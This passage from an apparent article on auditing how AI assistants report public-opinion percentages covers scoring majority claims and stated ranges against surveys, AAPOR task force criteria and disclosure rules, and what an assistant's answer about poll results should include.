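If the surveys could be off by 3 points, a result between 47% and 53% doesn't establish which side has the majority, and the best answer is "about evenly split". The auditor should score those questions separately and mark majority claims right or wrong only on the rest. If 96 questions remain and a model names the right majority on 85% of them, the margin of error is about 7 percentage points, so another model that scores 80% isn't clearly worse.

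To score stated uncertainty, the auditor asks the model for ranges that it is 90% sure contain the survey results, and checks whether about 90% of them do. That check alone would reward a model for always answering "0% to 100%". A standard remedy penalizes each range by its width in percentage points, plus 20 for every percentage point by which it misses the result. If the survey found 54%, a range of 50% to 60% gets a penalty of 10. A range of 55% to 57% gets 22, which is 2 for its width and 20 for missing by one point, and "0% to 100%" gets 100.

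An auditor can also work out a range for a model that doesn't give one. Bang and colleagues treated each of Claude Fable 5.2's percentages as if it came from a poll of 23 people, and the resulting 95% intervals contained 96% of the published shares. For a stated 56%, the interval is

$$56\pm 100\times 1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.56\times 0.44}{23}}\approx 56\pm 20$$

This margin is based on how the model's estimates have compared with survey results, rather than on repeated runs. It holds only on average for that kind of question, and some individual errors will be much larger.

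### What the AAPOR task force asks for

Pollsters have begun to write rules for AI in their own work. The AAPOR task force report by Rothschild and colleagues sets out four criteria, which also apply quite well to stated percentages.

| Criterion | The task force's question | In an audit of stated percentages |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | Does the tool do the intended task, or one that only resembles it? | Does the figure describe the public's opinion, or the model's own answer, or what people believe about each other? |
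| Performance | How well does it do the task, on measures chosen beforehand? | How large are the errors, and does the model beat simple baselines? |
| Sensitivity | Do small changes to the prompt, the data or the model alter the result? | Does the figure move when the request changes but the survey question doesn't? |
| Reliability | Does the same process give the same result when repeated? | Does the figure hold over repeated runs, and from month to month? |

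The task force puts validity first, since a good score may otherwise reflect success at some other task. It sets no universal pass marks, but it wants researchers to choose their own thresholds before they use a tool, test the tool again for each new task, and keep testing afterwards, especially with models connected to the internet. It also suggests periodically rerunning a fixed set of reference material to see whether the results drift, which suits an audit well. The task force warns against relying only on language models to grade other language models.

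Its disclosure list has two tiers. Under the first, researchers who use AI as an interviewer, a respondent or an analyst must disclose which task it did, describe its role in plain language, and report whether and how people checked its work and how many human respondents took part. The second tier, for studies that others may want to reproduce, includes the dates of use, the model's name and version, how the researchers accessed it, whether it retained earlier exchanges, its settings, the prompts and any documents it retrieved. An auditor should publish everything in the second tier.

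The required disclosures were awaiting a vote when the task force reported in May 2026. AAPOR's members voted in June, and the amended *Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) requires researchers to disclose what AI did in collecting or processing data and how they validated it. It also reserves words such as "poll" and "survey" for data that come mainly from human respondents.

An assistant that tells users about public opinion most resembles what the task force calls AI as a "briefer", which summarizes survey findings or lets people ask questions about them in ordinary language. The task force sees clear benefits for people without technical training, but warns that a fluent summary can hide uncertainty and weak data, and that non-experts may read too much into it. It recommends visible citations, checks on what the system retrieves, and guidance for users.

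Yet the task force generally exempts briefers from required disclosure, on the grounds that readers can inspect the finished report themselves. That is reasonable for a summary that sits next to its tables, but a reply of "about 56%" with no source gives the user nothing to inspect. The reply may not even be a briefing. If the assistant found no poll and produced the figure itself, it was acting as an estimator. The task force counts estimation among the analyst's tasks and does want it disclosed. The user often can't tell whether the assistant summarized a poll or produced the figure itself.

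The gap is understandable, since Rothschild and colleagues wrote for people who design and run surveys, and explicitly not for AI vendors or the general public. Survey makers choose a model, write the prompt and can check the output before anyone else sees it. Nobody outside the company controls a public assistant this way. An audit of one therefore has to use the app as users get it, with its hidden instructions, and should test it with search on and off and with memory of earlier chats cleared. It needs requests in ordinary users' words as well as carefully specified ones, because the loose request produced the 62%. It also has to count refusals, check whether the cited pages contain the figure, and repeat all the tests when the company changes the model.

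### What to tell the user

Most of the trouble in the bus example would have been visible to the user if the assistant had given the details a pollster must publish. AAPOR's code requires the sponsor, the exact wording, the population, the dates, the sample size, the method of weighting and a statement of limitations, among other things. No chatbot user wants all of that in a reply, but the source, date, population, wording and a range fit into a few sentences:

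> Yes, a small majority probably supports it. Three surveys of all adults in May 2026, by [names of the pollsters], found 52%, 54% and 56% in favor of "free bus travel for everyone under 18, paid for from local taxes". Allowing for the usual polling errors, the true figure is likely between 51% and 57%. Support may differ if the question doesn't mention taxes.

The names let the user check the figures, and the assistant should add who paid for a poll if the sponsor has a stake in the result. The quoted wording matters most here because wording accounted for the largest step in the audit. The range has to cover more than sampling error, and the assistant should widen it if the surveys are old or covered a slightly different population from the one the user asked about.

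If the assistant finds no poll, it should tell the user that and label any figure as its own estimate. Even for one of the strongest models of 2026, an estimate of 56% would need a range of roughly 36% to 76%, which is too wide to show whether most people support the policy.
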